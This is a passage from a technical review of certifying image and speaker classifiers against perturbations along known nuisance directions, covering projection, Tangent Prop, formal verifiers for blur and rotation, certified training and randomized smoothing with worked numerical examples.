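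Campbell and colleagues also show that factor analysis, though derived differently, performs essentially the same projection. The main difference is how the two methods weight the clusters when measuring lengths and angles. Nuisance attribute projection uses fixed weights, while factor analysis computes them from each recording. The proof of exact invariance works unchanged for fixed weights, but for weights computed from the recording it must also assume that changing the telephone doesn't change the weights.

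Systems of this type still made many errors. The best result in *Linear and non linear kernel GMM supervector machines for speaker verification* (Dehak, Dehak and colleagues, 2007) was an equal error rate of 6.3% on the main test of a 2006 evaluation by the US standards institute NIST. With the threshold set so that the two error rates are equal, the system accepts about one impostor in 16 and rejects about one genuine speaker in 16. This system combined projection with a normalisation of the speech models and a nonlinear comparison function, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of projection.

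Projection helps here by shrinking the distance between two recordings of one speaker more than the distance between recordings of different speakers. Suppose V is the horizontal axis, two recordings of one speaker differ by (3, 0.5), and recordings of two different speakers differ by (1, 2). The distances are 3.04 and 2.24, so the recordings of different speakers are closer together. Projection removes the horizontal component, which reduces the distances to 0.5 and 2.

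Projection cannot move two speakers further apart, and it may bring them very close together. Lu, Dong and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Subspace Within-Class Covariance Normalization for SVM-based Speaker Verification* that removing the nuisance directions does not guarantee a greater distance between speakers. Vesnicer and Mihelič assume that the subspace of speaker differences and the subspace of telephone effects meet only at zero, which prevents projection from making two speakers identical. But if two speakers differ along a direction 10° away from V, projection leaves only 17% of the distance between them, and random variation between recordings can easily hide the remaining difference.

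### Why ordinary training does not supply the invariance

Training does not always make a network insensitive to V, even when V is irrelevant to the task. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) analyses a case where the training data lie in a linear subspace and V consists of all directions orthogonal to it, so Px = 0 for every training input. This situation arises when a builder subtracts the average brightness from every training image and then deploys the network without that step.

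The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units. Unit i has the weight vector wᵢ, the score is the sum of uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x), and the sign of the score gives the class. During training, each example changes wᵢ by a multiple of the input x. Since x has no component in V, these changes don't affect the component of wᵢ in V, which keeps its random initial value however long training lasts.

Those leftover random weights make the score sensitive to V. Melamed and colleagues assume that:

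- the initial entries of wᵢ are normally distributed with variance 1/d,
- the output weights uᵢ are 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stay fixed,
- training uses gradient descent (full or stochastic) on the logistic loss, with no biases and no penalty on the weights.

Let a be the number of hidden units that are active at an input x from the data subspace. With probability at least 1 − e^(−k/16), the part of the score's gradient inside V has length at least √(ak/(2md)). If half the units are active and V has half of all dimensions, this lower bound is about 0.35.

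A large gradient alone does not prove that a small change flips the decision, because units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues prove that flips exist under the further condition k ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). Let a′ be the number of active units whose output weight has the opposite sign to the score. With probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−k/16) + d^(−1/2)), some perturbation in V flips the decision and has length at most

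8√2 · |score| · (m/a′) · √(d/k).

The perturbations for all inputs lie along the same line in V, and only their size and sign depend on the input. An attacker who finds this line for one input can reuse it for the others.

The condition on k is strict. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and only 100 hidden units, V needs about 67,000 of the 150,528 dimensions. If a quarter of the units are active and oppose the current decision, the bound on the length is about 68 times the score. With a score of 1, that is a third of the length of a typical image, which is not small. The theorem matters more for how the bound compares with the input length as d grows. When V has a fixed share of the dimensions and a′ is a fixed share of the units, the bound depends only on the score, while the length of an input with entries of ordinary size grows as √d.

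The theorem about flips does not apply to a single brightness direction, but the weights along that direction still stay random. A uniform shift of t changes the input of each hidden unit by t times a standard normal random number. If half the units are active and none switches, the score typically moves by about 0.7t. A shift of 0.3 would therefore move the score by about 0.2, enough to change the classification only of images already close to the boundary.

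Melamed and colleagues prove that starting from smaller weights or adding an L2 penalty reduces the gradient inside V. Reducing the initial weights' standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) keeps the gradient's length inside V below 1/√d, again with probability at least 1 − e^(−k/16). The L2 penalty pulls all weights towards zero. Each training step multiplies the untrained part of the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. With ηλ = 0.0001 and the image size above, reaching the same bound takes about 63,000 steps.

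Both proofs concern the gradient at an input and do not rule out changes in the predicted label. In experiments with three-layer networks, Melamed and colleagues attacked 200 points from a dataset of random points on a sphere and 200 from a dataset of handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Reducing the initial weights in the first layer increased the perturbation length needed for an attack inside V but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace.

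Replacing each wᵢ with its projection Qwᵢ removes all sensitivity to V. In this setting, it also leaves every score on the data subspace unchanged, because the data have no component in V.

Real data rarely have exactly zero variation in any direction. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 principal components hold 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The data still vary slightly in the other directions, so the weights along them receive some training. If the variation along V is unrelated to the label, training tends to reduce those weights, but a finite sample will not make them exactly zero. If the variation correlates with the label in the training set, training can lead the network to use it. Adding shifted copies of the training images weakens this correlation but doesn't produce exact invariance.

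### A penalty lowers the sensitivity but leaves some of it

Tangent Prop (Simard et al., 1991) measures how fast a network's outputs change along chosen directions at each training example and adds the square of that rate to the training loss. The network can still be sensitive to those directions if this reduces its errors enough.

A one-parameter example shows why a penalty does not reduce the sensitivity to zero. Let the sensitivity s be the rate at which a linear score changes with brightness. Suppose the ordinary training loss is ½(s − 1)², which is minimized at s = 1. Adding a penalty of ½μs² moves the minimum to s = 1/(1 + μ). The sensitivity is then 0.1 for μ = 9 and 0.01 for μ = 99.

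For a linear classifier, this may be enough. With a margin of 0.3 and a slope of s = 0.1, the image would have to darken by 3 to flip the decision, but pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Because the slope is the same everywhere, the builder can measure it and certify the decision up to a bounded amount of darkening.

In a network, the slope at a training example provides much less information. If the margin changes with a brightness shift t as 0.3 − 30t², the slope and the penalty are both zero at t = 0, but the input reaches the decision boundary at t = 0.1. The penalty also applies only at the training examples. A network trained with Tangent Prop therefore still needs a separate proof to be certified.

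Unlike projection, the penalty can handle rotation, where the tangent direction differs from image to image and no single Q removes all of these directions. It is also less sensitive to errors in the estimate of V, as Bai and colleagues found when they had only 64 pairs to estimate it from.

### When V carries information about the label

The accuracy lost to projection depends on how the classes differ. Suppose that two equally common classes have average inputs μ and −μ, and that every input contains independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best possible accuracy is Φ(‖μ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. After projection it is Φ(‖Qμ‖/σ). If ‖μ‖ = 2σ, the accuracy starts at 97.7%. It falls to 92.1% if half of the squared length of μ lies in V, and to 50%, the level of guessing, if all of it does. The formula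 does not depend on the dimension of V, so accuracy can fall to 50% when V is a single direction or stay at 97.7% when V has thousands of dimensions.

Projection doesn't reduce the best possible accuracy when Px, the part of the input inside V, adds no information about the label once Qx is known. Px can be useless on its own and still fail this condition. Suppose one sensor reads y + n, where y is the label (1 or −1) and n is normal noise with standard deviation 1, and another sensor reads only n. The second sensor alone reveals nothing about y, but subtracting its reading from the first gives y exactly. Removing the second sensor because its offset drifts reduces the best possible accuracy from 100% to 84%.

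Training one classifier on x and another on Qx, then comparing their accuracy, tests whether the projection removes useful information. If the classifier trained on Qx is less accurate, V contained information that was useful for that dataset, but the loss may be intended. In the digit experiment by Bai and colleagues, colour cues helped in training but misled the classifier at test time, so removing them was right. The comparison is therefore informative only on data that resemble the conditions of use.

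If V does carry label information, an exactly invariant classifier ignores changes that matter to the label. Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge (2019) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that ordinary networks also have this problem, which they called excessive invariance. They used an invertible network whose final layer splits into the class scores and all the remaining information about the image. They combined the scores of one image with the remaining information from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. They traced part of the problem to the standard training loss, which does not encourage a network to use every feature relevant to the class once a few suffice.

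The certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested had the same fault. Better training could not have fixed it while the certificate covered the same set of changes, because the classifier gives every input in a certified region the same label. If two of those inputs have different correct labels, it misclassifies at least one.

Defenders of certification can reply that the proof was sound but the set of perturbations was badly chosen. Pal and Vidal's *Certified Defenses Against Near-Subspace Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks* restricts the set by definition, counting a perturbation as an attack only if it leaves the correct label unchanged. In their model, each class occupies its own low-dimensional subspace, and a valid perturbation can be of any size as long as it keeps the input within the subspace of its class.

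Under this model, removing a fixed V is safe when V lies inside the subspace of every class. If one class occupies the plane of the first and third coordinates and another the plane of the second and third, a shift along the third coordinate never changes the correct label, so a classifier can ignore that coordinate. Pal and Vidal keep such directions and certify cone-shaped regions spanned by training examples. These regions can contain arbitrarily large changes in one direction without containing the reverse changes, which would suit a task where a lamp can only get brighter.

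The reply is right about where the error lies, but whoever chooses V must still decide whether a change along V can alter the correct label, and outside a mathematical model nobody has a formula for that label. For example, an equal drop in the readings of four pressure sensors on a pipeline may come from a fault in their shared power supply or from a leak. If an engineer removes the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) to protect against the fault, the classifier can never detect a leak that lowers all four readings equally, however large the drop.

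A person can inspect each direction, although this is harder when the directions lie in a network's internal features, as in methods that erase concepts from representations. The builder can also use the labelled data, by computing the length of Q(x − x′) for every pair of examples x and x′ with different labels. If the length is zero, no classifier invariant along V can classify both correctly. If it is a small number D and such a classifier does classify both correctly, the radii it can certify at x and x′ in the remaining directions add up to at most D. A person can then inspect the closest pairs. Some will be labelling mistakes, but if the classes are "lamp on" and "lamp off" and V is uniform brightness, many will be photographs of the same room with the lamp on in one and off in the other.

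## Proving a bounded certificate by analysing the network

A classifier that distinguishes "lamp on" from "lamp off" needs brightness information, so projection cannot be used to remove it. Its answer should still not change when the lamp flickers slightly, and a bounded certificate can guarantee this without changing the trained network. The builder proves, for one input x, that the decision is the same at x + Ba for every coefficient vector a = (a₁, …, aₖ) in a stated box, such as all coefficients between −0.2 and 0.2.

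### From d inputs to k

The first layer turns the changed input into

W₁(x + Ba) + b₁ = (W₁x + b₁) + (W₁B)a.

Since x and B are fixed, the first bracket is a constant vector, and W₁B is a matrix with k columns. Combining this first layer with the original later layers gives a network whose only input is a and whose scores equal the original network's scores at x + Ba. For a uniform brightness change to a 224 by 224 colour image, this reduces the number of inputs from 150,528 to one. The constant vector depends on x, so each image needs its own network and proof. If W₁B = 0, the scores do not depend on a, which is the exact invariance described in the previous section.

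The reduction also preserves how the pixels change together. The four-pixel classifier, with weights (1, 1, −1, 0) and a threshold of 0.9, keeps a score of at least 1.0 under brightness shifts of up to 0.2. A verifier given only each pixel's range must also allow the first two pixels to fall by 0.2 while the third rises by 0.2, so it obtains a lower bound of 0.6 and cannot certify the decision.

Some benchmarks incur this loss. In MetaRoom, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a camera in a room moves along one axis or turns around another, and the network must still recognise the object in view. Each motion has a single parameter, but the benchmark specifies the resulting images by a lower and an upper bound on each of 5,376 pixel values. Any verifier that handles pixel ranges can read this format, but it must also account for images that no camera position produces.

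To model the limits of the camera, we can clip each pixel value v to between 0 and 1 by computing ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). A layer of ReLU units between the perturbation and the original network does this, and the problem still has k inputs. For the four-pixel image, an analysis that includes this layer correctly finds that the label flips at a darkening of 0.25, instead of 0.3.

### Following a line through the network

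For k = 1, the question can be answered exactly with an algorithm from Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. The algorithm cuts a line segment in the input space into pieces on which the network's scores change at a constant rate. It works for networks built from ReLUs and other piecewise-linear layers.

The algorithm goes through the network layer by layer. A linear layer maps a segment to another straight segment, so it requires no cuts. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever one of the layer's inputs changes sign. On a segment from Q to R, input i crosses zero at the fraction −Qᵢ/(Rᵢ − Qᵢ) of the way, if this fraction is between 0 and 1. The algorithm cuts the segment at all such points, computes where the layer sends each piece, and passes the resulting pieces to the next layer.

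On every final piece, the original class's score minus any other class's score is linear in a, so its minimum lies at one end of the piece. Evaluating the network at the cut points therefore shows whether the claim holds at every point between them. In exact arithmetic, the method is sound and complete.

Suppose the margin of an image along one direction is

s(a) = 1 − 1.2·ReLU(a) − 0.5·ReLU(−a − 0.5).

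On the range from −1 to 1, the first unit switches at a = 0 and the second at a = −0.5. The margin is 0.75 at −1, 1 at −0.5, 1 at 0 and −0.2 at 1. It changes sign only on the last piece, where it equals 1 − 1.2a and reaches zero at a = 0.833. The claim for the whole range is false, but the builder can certify all values of a from −1 up to just below 0.833.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the algorithm to ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Along one line of approach, they found a stretch where the network advises a strong left turn, surrounded by a region where it advises a weak one. The stretch did not appear in a plot made from sampled points.

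Each ReLU layer with m units can cut each piece at most m times, so l layers produce at most (m + 1)ˡ pieces. For a fixed number of layers, this bound grows only polynomially with the network's width. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result for perturbations in all directions, because a line allows far fewer combinations of active units. The bound is still very large for a deep network, but most units keep the same sign along a short line, so they add no cuts. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often finishes in seconds on networks with over 60,000 units. The line can also pass through the input space of an image generator placed in front of the classifier.

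If the coefficient can take only finitely many values, robustness can be proved by running the network on all of them. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) did this for blur filters that replace each pixel with the average of a square around it. The side of the square is a whole number of pixels, so a 32 by 32 image has only 31 blurred versions. Brightness can be checked the same way if a device shifts an 8-bit image by whole levels, since there are only 511 possible shifts. The check runs the deployed network itself, so it accounts for rounding errors. However, two independent directions with 511 values each require 261,121 runs.

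### Bounds for several directions

An exact partition also takes much more computation as k grows. With k = 2, each ReLU in the first layer switches along a line in the plane of coefficients, and these lines cut the plane into polygons. For a single layer of 100 units, the largest possible number of regions is 101 for k = 1, 5,051 for k = 2 and about 79 million for k = 5. Later layers cut these regions further. Most verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box instead of listing the regions.

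Interval bounds require the least computation. The verifier computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units that feed it. For s(a) on the range from −1 to 0.7, ReLU(a) lies between 0 and 0.7. The input of the second unit lies between −1.2 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 0.84 − 0.25 = −0.09, which does not prove that it is positive. The true minimum is 0.16, at a = 0.7. The bound is too low because it combines the first unit's worst value, which occurs at a = 0.7, with the second unit's worst value, which occurs at a = −1.

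A tighter method has to record that both units depend on the same a. Consider a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The straight line u(z − l)/(u − l) joins the ends of the ReLU's graph and never lies below it. On the range from −1 to 0.7, this gives

ReLU(a) ≤ 0.412(a + 1) and ReLU(−a − 0.5) ≤ 0.294(0.7 − a).

Substituting both into the margin gives s(a) ≥ 0.403 − 0.347a. This line is lowest at a = 0.7, where it equals 0.16, so the linear bounds prove the claim.

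Zonotopes and linear relaxations both use this upper line but differ in the lower one. A zonotope represents every quantity in the network as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables between −1 and 1. It adds a new variable for each uncertain ReLU, which confines the output between two parallel lines. In a linear relaxation, the lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. The widely used verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly are based on linear relaxation.

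Neither method is always exact. In s(a), both units have negative weights, so only the upper lines matter. In the margin

r(a) = 0.2 + ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 0.5),

the first unit has a positive weight and needs a lower line. On the range from −1 to 1, the true minimum is 0.2. The best slope for the lower line gives ReLU(a) ≥ a/4, and the upper line gives ReLU(a − 0.5) ≤ (a + 1)/4, so the bound on r is −0.05.

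| Lower bound on the margin | s(a), −1 to 0.7 | r(a), −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Intervals | −0.09 | −0.30 |
| Zonotope | 0.16 | −0.30 |
| Linear relaxation, best slope | 0.16 | −0.05 |

### Splitting the box

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier can cut the box of coefficients in two and bound each part separately. For s(a), a cut at 0 is enough, even with interval bounds. Between −1 and 0 the first unit is off, and the bound is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Between 0 and 0.7 the second unit is off, and the bound is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. Both bounds are positive, which proves the claim for the whole range.

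Branch and bound repeats this step automatically. For each box, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin and discards the box if the bound is positive. Otherwise it runs the network at one or more points in the box. A negative margin at any point is a counterexample and ends the search. If the verifier finds none, it splits the box in half and repeats the process on each half. The bounds become exact as the boxes shrink, so in exact arithmetic the search always ends unless the smallest margin is zero.

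Tighter bounds need fewer cuts. For r(a), linear relaxation proves the claim after one cut at 0, because both units are off to the left of the cut and the margin is at least 0.2 + a/2 to the right. Interval bounds need a second cut, at 0.5. But linear relaxation takes longer for each box, so which method is faster depends on the network.

k has its largest effect on the number of boxes. Cutting every coefficient's range into ten parts gives 10 boxes for k = 1, 10,000 for k = 4 and 10¹⁶ for k = 16. A good verifier can avoid most of this growth, except in the worst case, by cutting only where a bound fails and along the coefficients that matter most. For perturbations with many dimensions, verifiers usually split on the ReLUs instead, treating each uncertain one once as on and once as off. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner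 and Lomuscio, 2025) states that splitting the input works particularly well when the network has few inputs, as it does here for small k.

### Uneven lighting and blur

A bias field is a smooth variation in brightness across an image, such as the one a scanner produces when it is more sensitive in the middle than at the edges. The field multiplies the pixel values, so the columns of B depend on the image. For a given image, though, the change is still linear in the field's coefficients. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (Henriksen, Hammernik, Rueckert and Lomuscio, 2021) encodes the field as an extra layer in front of the network.

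*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a benchmark based on their design. Its CIFAR-10 classifier has eight convolutional layers. With the extra layer, the network has 16 inputs, about 45,000 units and 363,000 parameters. Each input may vary by up to 0.06, and a tool has five minutes per image. These 16 coefficients are few compared with an image's 3,072 pixel values but many for input splitting, because halving each range once gives 65,536 boxes.

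Brückner and Lomuscio brought blur down to a single coefficient. A blur filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the table of weights is its kernel. They mix the kernel that leaves the image unchanged with the kernel of the full blur, in the proportions 1 − a and a. Filtering is linear in the kernel, so the changed image is

x + a(blur(x) − x).

The perturbation subspace is the line spanned by blur(x) − x, and the certificate covers the images x + a(blur(x) − x) for a from 0 up to a chosen maximum. For a small diagonal camera shake, the full blur kernel gives a weight of 1/3 to each of three pixels on a diagonal. At strength a, the centre pixel has weight 1 − 2a/3 and the other two have a/3 each. A sharpening filter fits the same formula.

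They tested 45 queries on three small classifiers of handwritten digits and 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images on ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million parameters. The table gives the number of queries certified for two of the filters.

| Kernel size | Strength up to | Digits: box blur (of 45) | Digits: sharpening (of 45) | ResNet18: box blur (of 50) | ResNet18: sharpening (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
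| 3 | 1.0 | 44 | 45 | 32 | 46 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 36 | 45 | 22 | 43 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 36 | 45 | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 9 | 43 | 10 | 40 |

None of these queries ran out of time, and for every uncertified one, the verifier found a strength of blur that changes the decision. The figures therefore measure how robust the networks are on these images, whereas an incomplete method gives only a lower bound. Robustness also varied with the angle of camera shake, which a single average would hide. With a kernel of size 9 at full strength, the digit classifiers passed 36 of 45 queries for shake at 90° but only 13 for shake at 135°.

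An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022) covers every averaging kernel of a given size at once. It lets each pixel take any value between the darkest and the brightest pixel in its neighbourhood, independently of the others. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran it on the same networks and on four other CIFAR-10 classifiers, it certified no queries, even for kernels of size 3. Most runs ended with a counterexample, but because each pixel's value is chosen separately, the counterexample may not be an image that blurring could produce.

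Using a single coefficient narrows the claim. A mixture of the sharp and blurred images describes a camera that stays still for part of the exposure and then shakes. A shake half as long, or at a different angle, has a different kernel and needs a separate proof.

Some blur does not fit any mixture of fixed kernels. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes the verification of an industrial wildfire detector whose sensor blurs a small target according to four parameters: two for its position, one for the spread and one for its intensity. The manufacturer's formula for the blur contains operations that current verifiers do not support, so the project team trained a second network to imitate the formula and placed it in front of the detector. The combined network takes the four parameters as inputs, but the proof holds for the imitation rather than the formula. The certificate therefore depends on an empirical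 finding, reported in *veriFIRE*, that the imitation's error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

### Enclosing the curve of a rotation

Rotating an image by an angle θ moves it along a curve, which does not fit the form x + Ba. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2023) identifies enclosing this curve as the main computational bottleneck for verifiers of such changes. DeepG, published by Balunović, Baader and colleagues in 2019, encloses the curve between linear bounds. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues explain DeepG in three steps and present a faster version, Super-DeepG.

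DeepG treats each pixel's value as a function of θ. It first samples several angles and looks for the straight line that stays below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap. It finds a line above them in the same way. These lines are provisional because the curve may cross them between samples.

The ring of eight pixels shows how this happens. With one bright patch, the first pixel has the value cos θ. Suppose DeepG samples it at 0°, 15° and 30°, where the values are 1, 0.966 and 0.866. The line through the first two points lies on or above all three samples and has the smallest possible average gap. But at 7.5° the pixel's value is 0.991, which is above the line's value of 0.983.

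The second step computes a Lipschitz constant L for the difference between the curve and the line, and the third uses it to move the line far enough. Over an interval of angles, the difference cannot exceed its value at the midpoint by more than L times half the interval's width. In the example, L is 0.37 per radian. Treating the range from 0° to 30° as a single interval requires raising the line by 0.097. Using six equal intervals reduces this to 0.025, and using a hundred reduces it to 0.0095, close to the minimum of 0.0085. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the worst value until the correction is accurate enough.

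This gives each pixel a lower and an upper bound, both linear in the same θ. A verifier can then treat the perturbation much like a one-dimensional subspace with a small independent error added to each pixel. Intervals are the special case where both lines are flat, so they lose the information that all the pixels rotate by the same angle.

Super-DeepG replaces the two slow parts. A best line must touch at least one sampled point, since otherwise it could be moved closer to the points. So instead of using a solver, Super-DeepG tries each sampled point, computes the best slope through that point from a formula, and keeps the best line. For the correction, it divides the range into equal intervals from the start instead of splitting them one at a time. A graphics processor can carry out both calculations for all pixels at once.

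Cohen and colleagues compared the two on 100 test images per network.

| Change | Correct without any change | Certified: DeepG | Certified: Super-DeepG | Seconds per image: DeepG | Seconds per image: Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.7 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.7 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.1 | 0.83 |
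| Digits, shift in two directions | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.9 | 1.34 |

The largest speed-up, 526 times, comes from comparing DeepG on a CPU with Super-DeepG on a GPU, so part of it is due to the hardware. However, DeepG cannot use a GPU, and the redesign was meant to remove that limitation. Cohen and colleagues did not consider smoothing over the angle as an alternative, because they wanted a guarantee with no chance of error.

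Both methods split the rotation range into pieces before they compute bounds, and the size of the pieces strongly affects how many images they certify. For the digits, Super-DeepG certified 86% of images with 6° pieces and 98% with 1° pieces. Using more than ten sample angles per piece brought no significant gain.

FGV, a verifier from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, instead encloses the pixels with intervals, which is very fast, and makes up for the loose bounds by using far more pieces. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, it certified only 23% of images for rotations up to 10°, even with a million pieces, while Super-DeepG certified 65% with 20 pieces. Since FGV needs so many pieces for one parameter, it is unlikely to work for two.

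### Networks trained to be certified

A good verifier cannot certify a network that is not robust. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends the same kind of bounds to camera motion in front of a flat surface and applies them to a classifier used to inform pilots whether the runway is visible. The classifier's developers did not train it for robustness. The method certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. Some of the remaining images may also be robust, since the enclosure is not exact, but these certification rates are too low to support a safety case.

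Certified training addresses this by including the verifier in training. At each step, the training program computes interval bounds on the scores over the whole set of allowed changes, uses them to derive an upper limit on the worst-case loss, and adjusts the weights to lower that limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a family of methods that combine this limit with the loss on the worst perturbation an attack can find, because the limit alone is often far too pessimistic. Most of this work deals with small changes to every pixel, but *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) addresses motion blur from camera shake.

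Cohen and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture on rotations, one of them trained specifically for FGV. With pieces of 0.0002°, FGV certified 63% of images on the specially trained network and 19% on the other. Super-DeepG certified 63% on the first and 65% on the second. The first of these two figures comes from 10,000 images and the second from only 100, so the two-point gap means little. In this case, the special training mainly made the network easier to certify with a method that needs little computation, and a more precise verifier did about as well without it.

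## Certificates obtained by adding noise

The verifiers in the previous section follow a perturbation through every layer, so they need the network's weights and slow down as the network grows. Randomized smoothing needs only the labels the network predicts for many noisy copies of an input. It uses them to calculate how far the input can move before the most frequent label could change. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019.

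Adding noise can help certify a classifier against perturbations in a known subspace V in two ways. One is to remove the input's component in V and add noise to what is left, which gives a certificate with no limit along V. The other is to keep that component and add noise along V, which gives a bounded certificate inside V and none outside it.

### A vote among noisy copies

Let h be an ordinary classifier, and let ε be random noise whose entries are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g assigns to x the label that h returns most often on x + ε. Nobody can compute these frequencies exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them:

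1. Run h on a small batch of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most frequent label, say A, as the candidate.
2. Run h on a fresh and much larger batch, such as 10,000, and count how often it returns A.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of A.
4. If p is at most 1/2, abstain. Otherwise, return A with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard normal number falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.641.

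The second batch has to be fresh because A may have been the most common result in the first by chance, and reusing those copies would bias the estimate upward. The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. If h returns A on 9,100 of 10,000 copies, then with 99.9% confidence the true probability of A is at least about 0.90, which gives a radius of 0.64. Using the raw share of 0.91 would give a radius of 0.67, but without the stated confidence.

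Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius. When all n copies get the label A, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on the probability of A is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, the radius is therefore at most 1.60 for 10,000 copies and 2.17 for a million, so a hundred times the computation raises the limit by about a third.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides the content of the image, so p falls. For a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, which is as long as a typical image, but it yields a radius of only 0.64 when p is 0.9. Builders therefore train h on noisy images. The certificate applies only to g, so a builder who certifies g and then deploys h to save time has no certificate for the deployed system.

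### Where the radius comes from

The formula has to hold for every classifier that returns A with probability p on noisy copies of x, because the procedure uses no other information about h. For a perturbation δ of length r, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing identifies which of these classifiers has the largest drop in its probability of A when the input moves by δ. That classifier returns A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and a different class on the other side.

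For this worst case, only the noise along δ matters. The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, since that is where normal noise stays on the near side with probability p. Moving the input by r towards the boundary reduces the probability of A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The worst-case probability of A under a perturbation of length r exceeds 1/2 exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the probability of A to 0.75 at worst, so A still wins the vote.

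A linear classifier is such a worst case, so smoothing should reproduce its exact radius. The four-pixel classifier has a margin of 0.3 and a weight vector of length √3. Noise with σ = 0.5 changes its score by a normal amount with standard deviation 0.5√3, which gives p = Φ(0.346) = 0.635 and R = 0.173. This is the distance to the decision boundary calculated at the start. (The sampled bound would be slightly lower.)

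With more than two classes, a builder can also compute an upper confidence bound p₂ on the probability of the runner-up. The radius is then (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). If σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the radius grows from 0.641 to 0.73.

### Projection turns the ball into a cylinder

Pfrommer and colleagues write their projection with a matrix U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions to keep. In the notation used here, UUᵀ = Q, and V consists of the vectors that Uᵀ maps to zero. Their classifier g reduces the input x to the d − k numbers Uᵀx, adds noise to them, multiplies by U to rebuild an image, and runs h on it. It therefore returns the most frequent label of h(Qx + ε), where ε is noise in the orthogonal complement of V.

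A perturbation δ changes the projected input from Qx to Qx + Qδ, so δ affects g only through the residual Qδ. The smoothing argument, applied in the remaining d − k dimensions, shows that g keeps its label whenever the residual is shorter than R. The certified region is therefore the set of all δ with ‖Qδ‖ < R, which is a ball of radius R in the directions orthogonal to V, extended without limit along V. It contains the ordinary norm ball of radius R because Qδ is never longer than δ.

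For the four-pixel classifier, smoothing after projection gives 0.3 divided by the length of Qw, or 0.181, which is again the exact radius.

The projection makes the certified region unlimited along V, and the noise determines its width in the complement. Adding noise only in the complement without projecting gives no guarantee along V, because h still receives Px unchanged. If V is slightly wrong, a long perturbation along the true direction leaves a residual outside V, which counts against R.

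Pfrommer and colleagues derived V from the training images rather than from a known nuisance such as brightness. They computed the images' principal components, kept those with the most variance, and let V be the span of the rest. For CIFAR-10 they kept 450 of 3,072 directions, which left V with 2,622 dimensions. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they kept 150, which left 2,922. They then briefly retrained the networks on the projected images.

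### Attacks along the discarded directions

A guarantee along these directions is worth having only if someone could exploit them. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked networks without the projection, using only perturbations in the low-variance directions. These were the directions that remained after removing the leading components, which accounted for 99% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 95% in SVHN. The attack needed about four times the change per pixel to succeed as often as an unrestricted attack. It did much better than random noise of the same size, and people could still easily recognise the altered images. Because each step was slow to compute, the restricted attack took 5 optimisation steps against 40 for the unrestricted one, so a longer search might have succeeded with smaller changes.

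They then attacked two smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10, one with projection and one without. The table shows accuracy under attack on 500 images when the attacker had to stay almost entirely inside V and when the attacker could add a residual of length up to 1.

| Largest change per pixel (of 255 levels) | Inside V: plain smoothing | Inside V: with projection | Residual up to 1: plain smoothing | Residual up to 1: with projection |
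|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76% | 79% | 34% | 35% |
| 16 | 71% | 79% | 28% | 35% |
| 32 | 59% | 79% | 20% | 35% |

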